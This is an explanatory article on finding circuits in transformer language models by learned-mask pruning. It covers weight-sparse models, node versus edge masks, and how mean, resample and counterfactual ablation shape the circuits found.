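# Finding circuits in language models by pruning nodes with mean ablation and learned masks

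## Circuits, transformer activations and pruning

Circuit pruning is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a model computes its output. It identifies which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour by searching for the smallest set of internal units that can still produce it when every other unit is held at a constant value. Researchers usually apply it to transformers, the architecture behind most current language models.

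In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published a version of circuit pruning that works on single numbers inside the model, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code and looked for the units behind 20 simple behaviours, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For that behaviour, 12 of the model's many thousands of units were enough to do the task almost perfectly. One has to know what these units are to follow how the team found them or to judge whether the 12 explain anything.

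### Reading from and writing to the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In a transformer, each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that the layers update one after another. Each coordinate of this vector is a residual channel. Most of the models Gao and colleagues trained have 2,048 channels and 8 layers.

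Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, and writes to the stream by adding its result back in. Each layer has an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), so a stream *h* that enters the layer changes in two steps:

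*h*′ = *h* + Attn(*h*)

*h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

In these equations, each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so the stream at any depth equals the token's embedding (its starting vector) plus everything that earlier layers have added. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that this additive structure lets researchers split a computation into contributions from individual components.

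The MLP works on each token position separately. One of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual channels, adds a constant, and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a multiple of this activation to each channel it writes to. For all the neurons together,

MLP(*h*) = *W*₂ σ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂,

where each row of *W*₁ holds the weights with which one neuron reads, each column of *W*₂ holds the weights with which it writes, and σ is the nonlinear function. If an entry of *W*₁ is zero, the neuron ignores that channel. If an entry of *W*₂ is zero, it leaves that channel alone.

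Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes three short vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, then divides each result by the square root of the number of coordinates in a key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head uses the weights to average the values, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and values determine what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions can be considered separately. In the quotation-mark behaviour, for instance, a key marks where the string opened and a value carries the type of quote. A single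 coordinate of a query, key or value is an attention channel. Gao and colleagues mostly gave each head 16 query, 16 key and 16 value channels.

Before each block reads the stream, a normalisation layer rescales it to keep its values in a steady range. The common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of all the channels and divides by their standard deviation. Gao and colleagues used RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. They wanted zero to have a special meaning in the stream, and RMSNorm leaves a zero channel at zero. Normalisation makes it harder to treat contributions to the stream separately, because the divisor depends on every channel. Removing one large contribution therefore rescales all the others. Elhage and colleagues mostly set this aside, on the grounds that for a given input the layer amounts to a fixed linear map and a rescaling.

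Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many predictions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model scores 0 if it gives the correct token a probability of 100%, 0.69 if it gives it 50%, and 4.6 if it gives it 1%, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Gao and colleagues usually pruned until the loss on the chosen behaviour reached 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% on the correct token.

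### Circuits and superposition

One can draw a transformer's computation as a graph, with units as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a part of this graph that accounts for one behaviour. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Their algorithm kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. How much a circuit explains depends heavily on the size of its nodes, which are typically whole attention heads and MLP layers. An MLP layer of GPT-2 Small contains 3,072 neurons, so knowing that the layer is in a circuit tells us little about what it computes.

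Gao and colleagues use much smaller nodes. Each node is one MLP neuron, one query, key or value channel, or one read from or write to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. The smallest possible MLP circuit, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges.

At this resolution an ordinary language model is very hard to read. Most of its neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several apparently unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. It can't give each concept its own neuron, or even a direction perpendicular to all the others, so concepts lie along nearly perpendicular directions and share neurons. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream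 has channels. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers therefore outnumber the channels by about a hundred to one, and they have to pass information through those channels to just as many neurons in later layers.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) deliberately produced superposition and measured it. They trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Most of its neurons were easy to interpret. They then trained an ordinary, much narrower MLP to imitate the sparse one, and found that each neuron of the imitation mixed about 150 neurons of the original. Because the experiment forces this compression, it shows what superposition looks like but not how much of it occurs in ordinary models. Barez and colleagues still classify superposition in large language models as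 a hypothesis, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Shared neurons make pruning harder, whatever the cause. A mask can only keep or drop a whole neuron, so it cannot isolate the one concept in 150 that matters for the behaviour. If a concept is spread over many neurons, the mask has to keep them all. Gao and colleagues report that earlier pruning on dense models, whose weights are nearly all nonzero, produced circuits too large to interpret directly. A popular alternative is to use an auxiliary network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to translate the activations into a larger set of cleaner units, and then look for circuits among those. Gao and colleagues object that such circuits may reflect the chosen translation as well as the model, so they changed the model instead.

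### Weight-sparse models

A weight-sparse model is a transformer in which most weights are exactly zero. Gao and colleagues train such models with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The optimiser still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so a removed connection can return if it becomes useful. Training starts with a fully dense model, and the permitted number of nonzero weights usually shrinks over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

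The sparsity constraint is meant to discourage entanglement, since a neuron that can read and write only a few channels cannot easily spread one concept over hundreds of them. In the blog version of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the OpenAI team says that neurons in dense networks have thousands of connections, while neurons in its sparse models have a few dozen. Because the constraint fixes the number of nonzero weights but not the width, the researchers can also add neurons and channels without adding connections.

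Korznikov and colleagues imposed sparsity on activations rather than weights, so few neurons were active at a time but each could have any number of connections. Gao and colleagues also use a mild form of activation sparsity, keeping only the largest quarter of the activations at each kind of node.

There is decent evidence that weight sparsity makes circuits smaller and easier to interpret. At equal pretraining loss, circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than in a dense one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights make sense individually, far more than in dense models.

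A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a dense model with the same capability, both to train and to run. Much of this gap comes from hardware. Graphics processors get their speed from circuitry that multiplies solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, this circuitry performs about 989 trillion operations per second, against about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. It is inefficient when nonzero weights are scattered at random through a matrix. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but doubt that anything will close it, so they do not expect frontier models to be trained this way. Making a model of fixed size sparser gives simpler circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger eases this trade-off, but the team had not managed to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

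The pruning procedure runs on dense models as well as sparse ones, and Gao and colleagues ran it on both for comparison. A person is more likely to be able to understand the resulting circuit if the model is sparse.

### The procedure in outline

The researcher first picks a behaviour and collects prompts that call for it, each with a right and a wrong completion. Every node in the model then gets an on/off switch, and the full list of switches is called the mask. Switching a node off replaces its output with its average activation over the pretraining data, which is called mean ablation. This value is the same for every prompt and token, so it carries no information about the input to later layers. Gradient descent trains the mask while the model's weights stay fixed, using a loss that adds the cross-entropy on the prompts to a penalty for each node left on. An on/off switch has no useful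 gradient, so the training needs a workaround. The nodes that remain on, with the edges between them, are the circuit. The researcher tries to work out what each node responds to and what it passes on, then tests that explanation. One test is to ablate the circuit, leaving everything else intact, and see whether the behaviour fails.

### From compression to explanation

Pruning was in use long before it was applied to finding circuits. Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla were removing weights from neural networks in 1989, and most pruning research since then has shared their practical aim of making networks smaller and faster. Some early researchers hoped that pruned networks would also be easier to understand, but Conmy and colleagues judged in 2023 that this hope had led to little progress.

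Pruning to compress a network and pruning to explain it have different standards of success. A compressed network only has to keep working, so its remaining weights can be retrained even if this changes how it works. Pruning to explain must leave the remaining weights unchanged, because the aim is to find out what the original network was doing. The pruned model need not be of any practical use, and the method of Conmy and colleagues generally makes the network slower to run.

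Learned masks entered interpretability around 2020. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, froze trained networks and learned a binary mask over individual weights to find the part responsible for a given function. In a network that could both add and multiply, the mask for multiplication kept 3.8 times as many weights as the mask for addition. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used a similar method to look for subnetworks that perform grammatical tasks in Google's language model BERT.

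Training a mask may create an ability instead of finding one, and others had already shown that masking alone could adapt an image classifier to new tasks. To check for this, Cao and colleagues ran the same search on copies of BERT with randomised weights. On dependency parsing, which asks which word in a sentence depends on which, subnetworks of the real model scored 86.9. The score fell to 54.3 when all layers were randomised and only the word embeddings were kept, and to 39.8 when the embeddings were randomised too. On labelling parts of speech, keeping only the embeddings lowered the score much less, from 93.4 to 87.5, probably because the word alone often gives the answer away. Cao and colleagues also trained a small output layer along with each mask, which may account for some of the random networks' performance. The trained model clearly contained something that the search did not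 put there, but a respectable score after pruning is clearly weak evidence by itself. Whether a circuit that performs well also describes the model remains the main point of dispute about the method.

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits without learning a mask. Their algorithm tests one edge at a time and deletes it if the output barely changes. Gao and colleagues returned to learned masks and applied them to single nodes in models built to have few connections. OpenAI released their paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, on 13 November 2025 with an announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*. The paper was a poster at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026.

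## Choosing the behaviour and the units to prune

Pruning needs a score, so the researcher has to turn a loosely described ability into prompts on which the model is measurably right or wrong. Gao and colleagues use choices between two next tokens. Each example is a pair of prompts that differ only in the detail that decides the answer, and the right completion for one is wrong for the other. A circuit that ignores this detail predicts the same thing for both, so its average loss can't fall below 0.69 nats. To reach the usual target of 0.15 nats, the circuit has to carry the detail to the end of the prompt.

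Keeping the behaviour narrow helps. Conmy and colleagues point out that a vaguely defined behaviour may involve several circuits at once, and that the mixture is harder to interpret than a single circuit.

### Twenty choices in Python code

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks by hand. In the quotation-mark task, the two prompts in a pair differ only in the quotation mark that opens the string. In another task, a variable starts as either an empty set or an empty string, and the model later has to follow the variable's name with `.add`, which puts an item into a set, or `+=`, which extends a string. In the bracket-counting task, the model has to close a flat list with `]` and a list inside another list with `]]`.

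Most of the other tasks also concern small points of syntax. In the header of a `for` loop, the model should predict `in`, and in the header of a `while` loop, it should predict a colon. One task also depends on meaning, because the model has to guess from a file's name whether the program is about to read the file or write to it.

The wording of the prompts depends on how the model splits text into tokens. Gao and colleagues' tokeniser has only 2,048 tokens, and it may merge a quotation mark with different neighbours in different places. The team used strings that open right after a parenthesis because `("` and `('` are always single tokens. They chose sets and strings for the variable task for similar reasons. In the bracket task, it helps that `],` is a single token, because a bare `]` is then unlikely to mark the end of an inner list with more to follow.

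The model also has to be able to do the task. Jacob Drori made sure of this in a 2026 replication on English text, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. For the task of ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark, Drori kept only sentences for which a dense model gave the right mark a probability above 30%, and above 80% when only the two marks were compared.

Drori computed the loss in two ways, and the choice affects what the circuit must contain. For the punctuation task and one of the two pronoun tasks, he computed it over only the two candidate tokens. A circuit can then score well by giving "him" a higher probability than "her", even if both probabilities are tiny. For the other pronoun task, he computed it over the whole vocabulary, so the circuit also had to make a pronoun likely.

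### What the prompts leave out

Pruning removes whatever the prompts do not require. Every prompt in the quotation-mark task ends where a closing quote is due, so the task does not test how the model recognises that a string is finished. In a second version of the variable task, the variable is always called `current`. Gao and colleagues describe a circuit for this version in which an attention head finds the right place by matching the embedding of that name. The task does not require the circuit to work for any other name.

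Sometimes two rules both give the right answer on every prompt used for pruning. Drori used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first name. If the two names always differ in gender, a circuit can choose the pronoun that matches the first name or the one that doesn't match the second. The second rule always fails when both names have the same gender, so such prompts would separate the two rules. Drori pruned without them, and many runs produced a circuit that follows the second rule. The full model was usually right on same-gender prompts, so it cannot have relied on that rule.

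A circuit can also score well without doing the task. In the task about the years of a war, which Conmy and colleagues also studied, researchers usually measure how much more probability the model gives to later years than to earlier ones. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, note that a circuit could do well on this measure by always answering 99. They added a score that counts only the ten years on either side of the starting year. They also tested each circuit on prompts that had not been used to find it, which earlier work had usually not done. This is sensible when a few hundred prompts determine the values of many thousands of switches.

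Even a change of vocabulary can alter the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that copy a token from earlier in the prompt. They found different edges when the prompts used common tokens than when they used rare ones, although the edges found with one kind of token generally helped with other kinds.

### Where the mask acts

Gao and colleagues put masks at four kinds of location in every layer. The table gives the number of nodes at each in a model with 2,048 residual channels.

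| Location of the mask | Nodes per layer |
|---|---|
| Channels read by the attention block and by the MLP, just after normalisation | 2 × 2,048 = 4,096 |
| Channels written by the attention block and by the MLP, just before the result is added to the stream | 2 × 2,048 = 4,096 |
| MLP neurons, after the nonlinear function | 4 × 2,048 = 8,192 |
| Queries, keys and values | 3 × 2,048 = 6,144 |
| Total | 22,528 |

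Eight layers contain 180,224 nodes. This count assumes that the MLP is four times as wide as the residual stream and that the heads together have as many query channels as the stream has channels, which means 128 heads with 16 query channels each. Both are common choices, and they fit the size of *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, the OpenAI release that the team used for the bracket and variable circuits. With these widths, eight layers have about 403 million weights, most of them zero, and the model's page lists 0.4 billion parameters.

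Each residual channel appears four times per layer in this count, as two reads and two writes. The mask can therefore stop one MLP from reading a channel while other layers still use it. The token embeddings and the output matrix have no masks, so they are part of every circuit. Every circuit also includes an unmasked table that Gao and colleagues added to their models, which adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the current token. If both prompts in a pair end in the same token, the table makes the same adjustments for both, so it cannot solve the task by itself.

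Attention multiplies each query channel by the matching key channel, so with separate masks each pair usually adds two nodes to the circuit. Gao and colleagues write that in retrospect they should have tied the two masks, which would leave 163,840 switches in the model above. A later section describes what happens when the pairs are merged.

One mask applies to all prompts and all token positions, so a key channel that the circuit uses only at the opening quote stays on at every other token too. The mask therefore can't show that a neuron matters only at the start of a prompt. If the model handles some prompts by a different route from the rest, the mask has to include both routes without showing which prompts use which. A shared mask is much smaller, though. Separate switches for each of the 256 positions in the models' context would bring the total to 46 million, and the fortieth token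 would have a different role from prompt to prompt.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, show that sharing a mask across positions can make circuits much larger than necessary. They scored each edge between whole heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 Small separately at each position. On the task about the years of a war, circuits that distinguished positions had orders of magnitude fewer edges than the usual kind and matched the full model about as well. For prompts of varying length, they label stretches of text by their role, such as the subject of the sentence, and treat each stretch as one position. This would be easy for the opening quote of a string, but it requires the researcher to decide in advance which parts of the prompt matter.

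### Nodes or connections

A node mask keeps or removes a node's entire output, so it can't represent that one later component uses the output and another ignores it. Suppose two neurons in the same MLP read the same residual channel, and the behaviour depends on only one of these connections. If both neurons are needed for other reasons, the mask has to keep both connections. Writes have the same problem. When layers 2 and 5 both write to a channel, a block in layer 7 that reads the channel receives the sum, even if only layer 2's contribution matters there.

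An edge mask has a separate entry for each connection. ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, builds one by testing the edges in turn, from the model's output backwards. For each edge, it replaces the signal passing along it with the signal from a prompt that does not call for the behaviour, and measures how far the prediction moves from that of the full model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If *G* is the full model, *H* the current circuit and *e* the edge, ACDC deletes the edge for good when

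*D*(*G* ‖ *H* without *e*) − *D*(*G* ‖ *H*) < τ,

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Each decision depends on what the algorithm has already deleted, and Conmy and colleagues report a case in which the order of the tests affected the results. The number of tests also grows in proportion to the number of edges.

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, learns all the entries together by gradient descent. A component *i*, such as an attention head or an MLP block, computes

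*y*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ( Σⱼ [ *z*ⱼᵢ *y*ⱼ + (1 − *z*ⱼᵢ) *ỹ*ⱼ ] ).

Here *y*ⱼ is the output of an earlier component *j*, *ỹ*ⱼ is its output on a paired prompt that calls for a different answer, and *z*ⱼᵢ is the mask entry for the edge from *j* to *i*. An entry of 1 passes *y*ⱼ to *i*, and an entry of 0 passes *ỹ*ⱼ instead, which is a form of counterfactual patching.

The formula makes edge masks use a lot of memory. In an ordinary transformer all later components read the same running total, but under an edge mask each component has its own set of *z* values and so receives a different sum. The program must therefore keep the output of every earlier component in memory, for both prompts, and compute a separate sum for each later component.

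Another drawback of pruning edges is their number. Any component can feed any later one, so *n* components have up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections, and doubling *n* roughly quadruples them. CodeLlama-13B has 3.87 million edges between heads and MLP blocks, while GPT-2 Small has 32,000. If each of the 180,224 nodes counted above could connect to every later one, there would be about 16 billion edges.

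Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over edges, works well at the level of heads and blocks. On a task about names in GPT-2 Small, with 200 examples and 96.6% of the edges removed, its circuit stayed closer to the full model than ACDC's, with a KL divergence of 0.25 against 0.92. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes and ACDC more than five hours. In CodeLlama-13B, Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100 processors for about 35 hours to find a circuit of 1,041 edges that evaluated logical expressions with 79% accuracy, against 82% for the full model. But learned edge masks are not clearly the best method. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a method that estimates the importance of edges from gradients, without training a mask, had the best average score on *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods.

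Bhaskar and colleagues first used masks only on edges, but had trouble removing a large share of them, so they gave each node a mask as well. An edge is kept only if its own mask and that of the node it comes from are both on, so the optimiser can remove many edges in one step by turning off one node's mask.

A node-level description hides more in some models than in others. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on five dense models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They tested each circuit first with only the edges ACDC had chosen, and then with every outgoing edge of any node that had at least one chosen edge, as most circuit studies do. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test. Where the gap was that large, most of the accuracy came from connections outside the proposed circuit.

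Gao and colleagues mask nodes because it is computationally simpler, though they say that pruning edges directly would be ideal. They still report a circuit's size in edges, counting every edge between the surviving nodes and taking the geometric mean over the 20 tasks. This avoids the mismatch that Bayat Makou and colleagues found, because the circuit Gao and colleagues test contains every edge they count. But some of those edges may not contribute to the behaviour, since the training penalises only nodes.

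Unnecessary edges should be a smaller problem in a weight-sparse model. In a dense model, 100 channels and 100 neurons that read from them add 10,000 edges to the count, even if few of those edges matter. A mask over individual weights might also be feasible in the sparsest models. With 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero, a model of 0.4 billion parameters has about 400,000 edges, little more than twice its number of nodes.

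### Coarse and fine units together

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, lets users work with either whole heads and MLP blocks or single neurons and channels, though the finer option takes more compute. Its attention channels are coordinates of a head's output, whereas Gao and colleagues mask queries, keys and values. A mask on the output can reduce what a head passes on, but it cannot separate that from how the model computes which positions the head attends to.

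*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan et al., 2025) prunes at several levels in one run. Each attention block, MLP block, head, attention channel, MLP neuron and MLP output channel has its own mask, for a total of 55,465 trainable mask parameters in GPT-2 Small. When a block is off, everything inside it is off too. Like Edge Pruning, the method uses counterfactual patching and hard concrete masks, which the section on training explains.

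The node-pruning method was tested on three standard tasks. In the names task, the model reads about two people and completes a sentence with the name of the one who receives something. In the pronoun task, it chooses "he" or "she" to fit a name. The years task is about the length of a war. The table compares the results with those for Edge Pruning from the same study.

| Task and method | Heads removed | MLP blocks removed | MLP neurons removed | Edges removed | KL divergence | Accuracy |
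|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, Edge Pruning | 43.1% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% | 0.169 | 95.2% |
| Names, node pruning | 76.4% | 50.0% | 73.6% | 93.7% | 0.466 | 95.8% |
| Pronouns, Edge Pruning | 72.2% | 0% | 0% | 98.9% | 0.070 | 98.8% |
| Pronouns, node pruning | 77.8% | 75.0% | 91.1% | 94.7% | 0.337 | 98.4% |
| Years, Edge Pruning | 75.0% | 0% | 0% | 98.8% | 0.044 | 97.0% |
| Years, node pruning | 93.8% | 50.0% | 90.9% | 99.2% | 0.048 | 99.2% |

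The zeros for Edge Pruning make it look worse than it is, because it has no masks inside an MLP block, and Haider and colleagues count all of a block's neurons as kept if any edge still connects the block to the circuit. Their own edge counts err in the other direction, because the researchers assume that all the remaining nodes are connected to one another. The KL divergence doesn't depend on either convention, and by that measure Edge Pruning came closer to the full model on all three tasks, though only slightly on the years task. So the node masks found circuits with far fewer active parts and similar accuracy, but those circuits reproduce the model's predictions somewhat less closely.

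The circuits are still far too large to read neuron by neuron. The circuit for names keeps 9,735 MLP neurons, and the circuit for years keeps 3,366. Haider and colleagues used dense models and did not try the method on weight-sparse ones.

Pruning nodes in GPT-2 Small took 6.3 gigabytes of memory, against 33 for Edge Pruning, because node masks do not require the program to store every earlier output. Haider and colleagues also report that it took under 6 minutes, against 46 for Edge Pruning. The Edge Pruning time matches to the second the one Bhaskar and colleagues published for an H100 processor, so the two methods may not have run on the same hardware.

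Because the method uses little memory, Haider and colleagues could prune Llama 3.1-8B on a single 40-gigabyte processor. It removed 91% of the attention heads and 28% of the MLP blocks on the names task, and 94.5% and 41% on the pronoun task. They ran no other method on this model because the others needed too many computing resources, so there are no other circuits to compare these with.

Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their masks do not show which of the surviving nodes exchange information. As a partial remedy, they ran edge pruning on the remaining nodes in GPT-2. On the names task, this raised the share of edges removed from 93.4% to 97.1% and lowered accuracy from 98.4% to 96.1%. The edge pruning needed only 1.3 gigabytes of extra memory because most of the nodes had already been removed.

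## Choosing what replaces a removed activation

When the mask switches a node off, the later layers still need a number in its place. If *a* is the node's activation on the current prompt, *m* its mask entry and μ the replacement value, those layers receive

*m* · *a* + (1 − *m*) · μ.

A mask entry of 1 keeps a node's real activation, and an entry of 0 replaces it with the mean, μ. The formula in the main text of Gao and colleagues' paper only multiplies each activation by 0 or 1, which would set every removed node to zero. The surrounding text makes clear that they used mean ablation, so anyone who reimplements the method has to add the term that supplies μ when the entry is 0.

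This is more than a technicality. The same model and the same prompts can give quite different circuits depending on μ.

### One node, six replacement values

Suppose a neuron is active only inside the parentheses of a function call, and every prompt in a task ends inside such parentheses. The neuron's activation is 5 on every task prompt. In the pretraining data, it is 5 on 2% of tokens and 0 on the rest, so its mean there is 0.1. Suppose also that the later layers can do the task only if they receive a value near 5. The table shows the value each kind of ablation substitutes for the neuron's activation.

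| Ablation | Replacement value | In the example | Must the circuit keep the neuron? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Mean ablation, pretraining data | The node's average over the pretraining data | 0.1 | Yes |
| Mean ablation, task data | The node's average over the task's prompts | 5 | No |
| Resample ablation | The node's value on another randomly drawn input | 5 if the input comes from the task; usually 0 if it comes from the pretraining data | Only if the input comes from the pretraining data |
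| Counterfactual patching | The node's value on the paired prompt, which calls for a different answer | 5 | No |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that gives the pruned model the lowest loss | About 5 | No |

With the task mean, the later layers still receive 5 when the neuron is removed, so the mask can drop the neuron, and everything earlier in the model that works out whether the code is inside a function call, without changing the loss. With the pretraining mean, the later layers receive 0.1 and fail, so the circuit has to include the neuron and whatever drives it.

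Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across a dataset and preserve the information that is constant. They count this as an advantage because it lets a researcher isolate a precise task and ignore, say, generic grammar processing. What counts as generic then depends on the dataset. The mean over the task dataset is a reasonable replacement for studying how the model chooses between two quotation marks when it is about to close a string, but it hides how the model determines that a quotation mark is due at all.

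Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not have one correct circuit, because the choice of ablation is part of the definition of the task. Their example comes from Conmy and colleagues, who tested search algorithms on two tiny transformers, each with weights set by a compiler to implement a known program. Conmy and colleagues defined the correct circuit as the edges the program needs under zero ablation, but their algorithms searched with activations from other prompts. Some of the information the program needs is the same in every prompt, so the search could drop the edges that carry it, which made the algorithms look fairly weak. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the definition and the search, and made all the algorithms ablate edges, each one recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

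The names of these methods are not standard. Miller and colleagues and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) both use "resample ablation" for what the table calls counterfactual patching. In the 2026 study, "mean ablation" uses an average over altered versions of the task's prompts, whereas Gao and colleagues average over the pretraining data. Two papers that both report mean ablation may therefore have replaced the same neuron's activation with different values, such as 5 and 0.1.

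*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) computes a separate mean for each token position in the task's prompts. If the third word of every prompt is a name, the mean at that position still indicates a name, so the circuit also receives that information without having to compute it. Gao and colleagues use one mean per node for all positions, which gives the circuit less information.

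### A mean that never occurs

If a node outputs only +1 after a double quote and −1 after a single quote, equally often, its mean is 0, a value the later layers never received from it in training.

Suppose a node's value is 1 or -1 equally often, so its mean is 0. Replacing the value with the mean may be harmless if the later layers only multiply it by a weight and add it to something else, because the result is then exactly halfway between the two cases. But suppose that one neuron passes on the value when it is positive, another passes on its size when it is negative, and a third node adds the two outputs. In the intact model the sum is always 1. With the mean in place the sum is 0, and training did not determine what the model should do with that value.

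Resample ablation avoids the problem because it inserts only +1 or −1, but half of the time it inserts the wrong one. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage a replacement can do. Deletion removes information that the later layers need, and spoofing inserts information that is false or conflicts with what the rest of the model has computed. They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and depends entirely on one component. If the component carries no information, the sensible output is 50% for each label, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If it carries its value from the other input, the classifier assigns probability 1 to the wrong label, and the loss is infinite.

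If a node carries the detail that decides the answer, counterfactual patching always replaces its activation with one that points to the wrong answer. This helps find such nodes, because removing one greatly increases the loss that the optimiser is minimising. It is less useful for measuring how much information a node carries.

### The case for the pretraining mean

Gao and colleagues use an appendix to defend mean ablation against objections raised in *Causal scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022). Chan and colleagues developed a strict test for explanations of a model, and they prefer to replace activations with values from randomly drawn inputs.

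One objection to mean ablation is that it moves the model outside its normal range of activations in an unprincipled way. Chan and colleagues give the example of a module with two outputs, whose values can be plotted as points in a plane. The average may lie where there are no points, as it does for the node that is always +1 or −1. Gao and colleagues reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes. They argue that even then, abnormal activations should harm performance much more often than help it.

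A related objection is that mean ablation affects measured performance unpredictably. Chan and colleagues imagine a model that estimates a quantity and has a module that is irrelevant on the data in question. Setting the module's output to its mean happens to raise the model's estimates. This improves estimates that were too low but worsens those that were already too high, in which case the module looks important. Gao and colleagues accept that this could add noise and make circuits look larger on average, but they think it unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is.

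Mean ablation also removes variation that the model may rely on. For example, a model with three modules might be trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. The model normally uses modules 1 and 2, but when module 2 is inactive, it uses module 3 instead and performs almost as well. Setting module 2 to its mean, which is zero in this example, causes the model to switch to module 3, so module 2 appears to do nothing. Inserting values of module 2 from other inputs does not cause this switch, and performance drops. To address this problem, Gao and colleagues also ablate the circuit itself and confirm that the behaviour fails. They say that this makes the problem less likely but does not rule it out.

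That test could fail to detect the problem. A mask could keep modules 1 and 3 and drop module 2, and the pruned model would perform well. Ablating modules 1 and 3 in the full model would destroy the behaviour, because module 1 is essential. The circuit would pass both tests even though it contains the backup, module 3, instead of module 2, which the model normally uses.

Language models do have backups, though Chan and colleagues call their own example somewhat unrealistic. When GPT-2 Small does the names task, some attention heads take over if others are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well ablating heads one at a time identifies these backup heads. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking this produced scored 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.753 with mean ablation and 0.691 with resample ablation. A ranking that accounted for what happens when other heads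 are ablated too scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all three replacements. Redundancy was a much bigger obstacle here than the choice of replacement, and resampling did no better than the mean.

Gao and colleagues also have a positive argument for the pretraining mean, which is that it gives more complete circuits than counterfactual patching. Their example is the set-or-string task, where a pair of prompts might look like this:

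| | Early in the prompt | Later in the prompt | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | `items = set()` | `items` | `.add` |
| Prompt B | `items = ""` | `items` | `+=` |

Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, but the name changes from pair to pair. To answer, the model has to carry the name to the right places, use it to find the line where the variable was created, and fetch the type from there. Under counterfactual patching, a removed node takes its value from the other prompt in the pair. A node that carries only the name has the same value in both prompts, so it still supplies the correct name after the mask removes it. The resulting circuit therefore includes the nodes that carry the type but omits those that copy the name to the end of the prompt. Replacing removed nodes with their pretraining means avoids this omission. The means are the same for every variable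 name, so the circuit has to include the nodes that copy it.

The task mean would have the same effect as the pretraining mean here, because the names differ from pair to pair. But in the team's other version of the task, the variable is always called `current`, so the task mean would supply the name even if the circuit didn't. Only zero ablation and replacements based on the pretraining data require the circuit to include the name in both versions.

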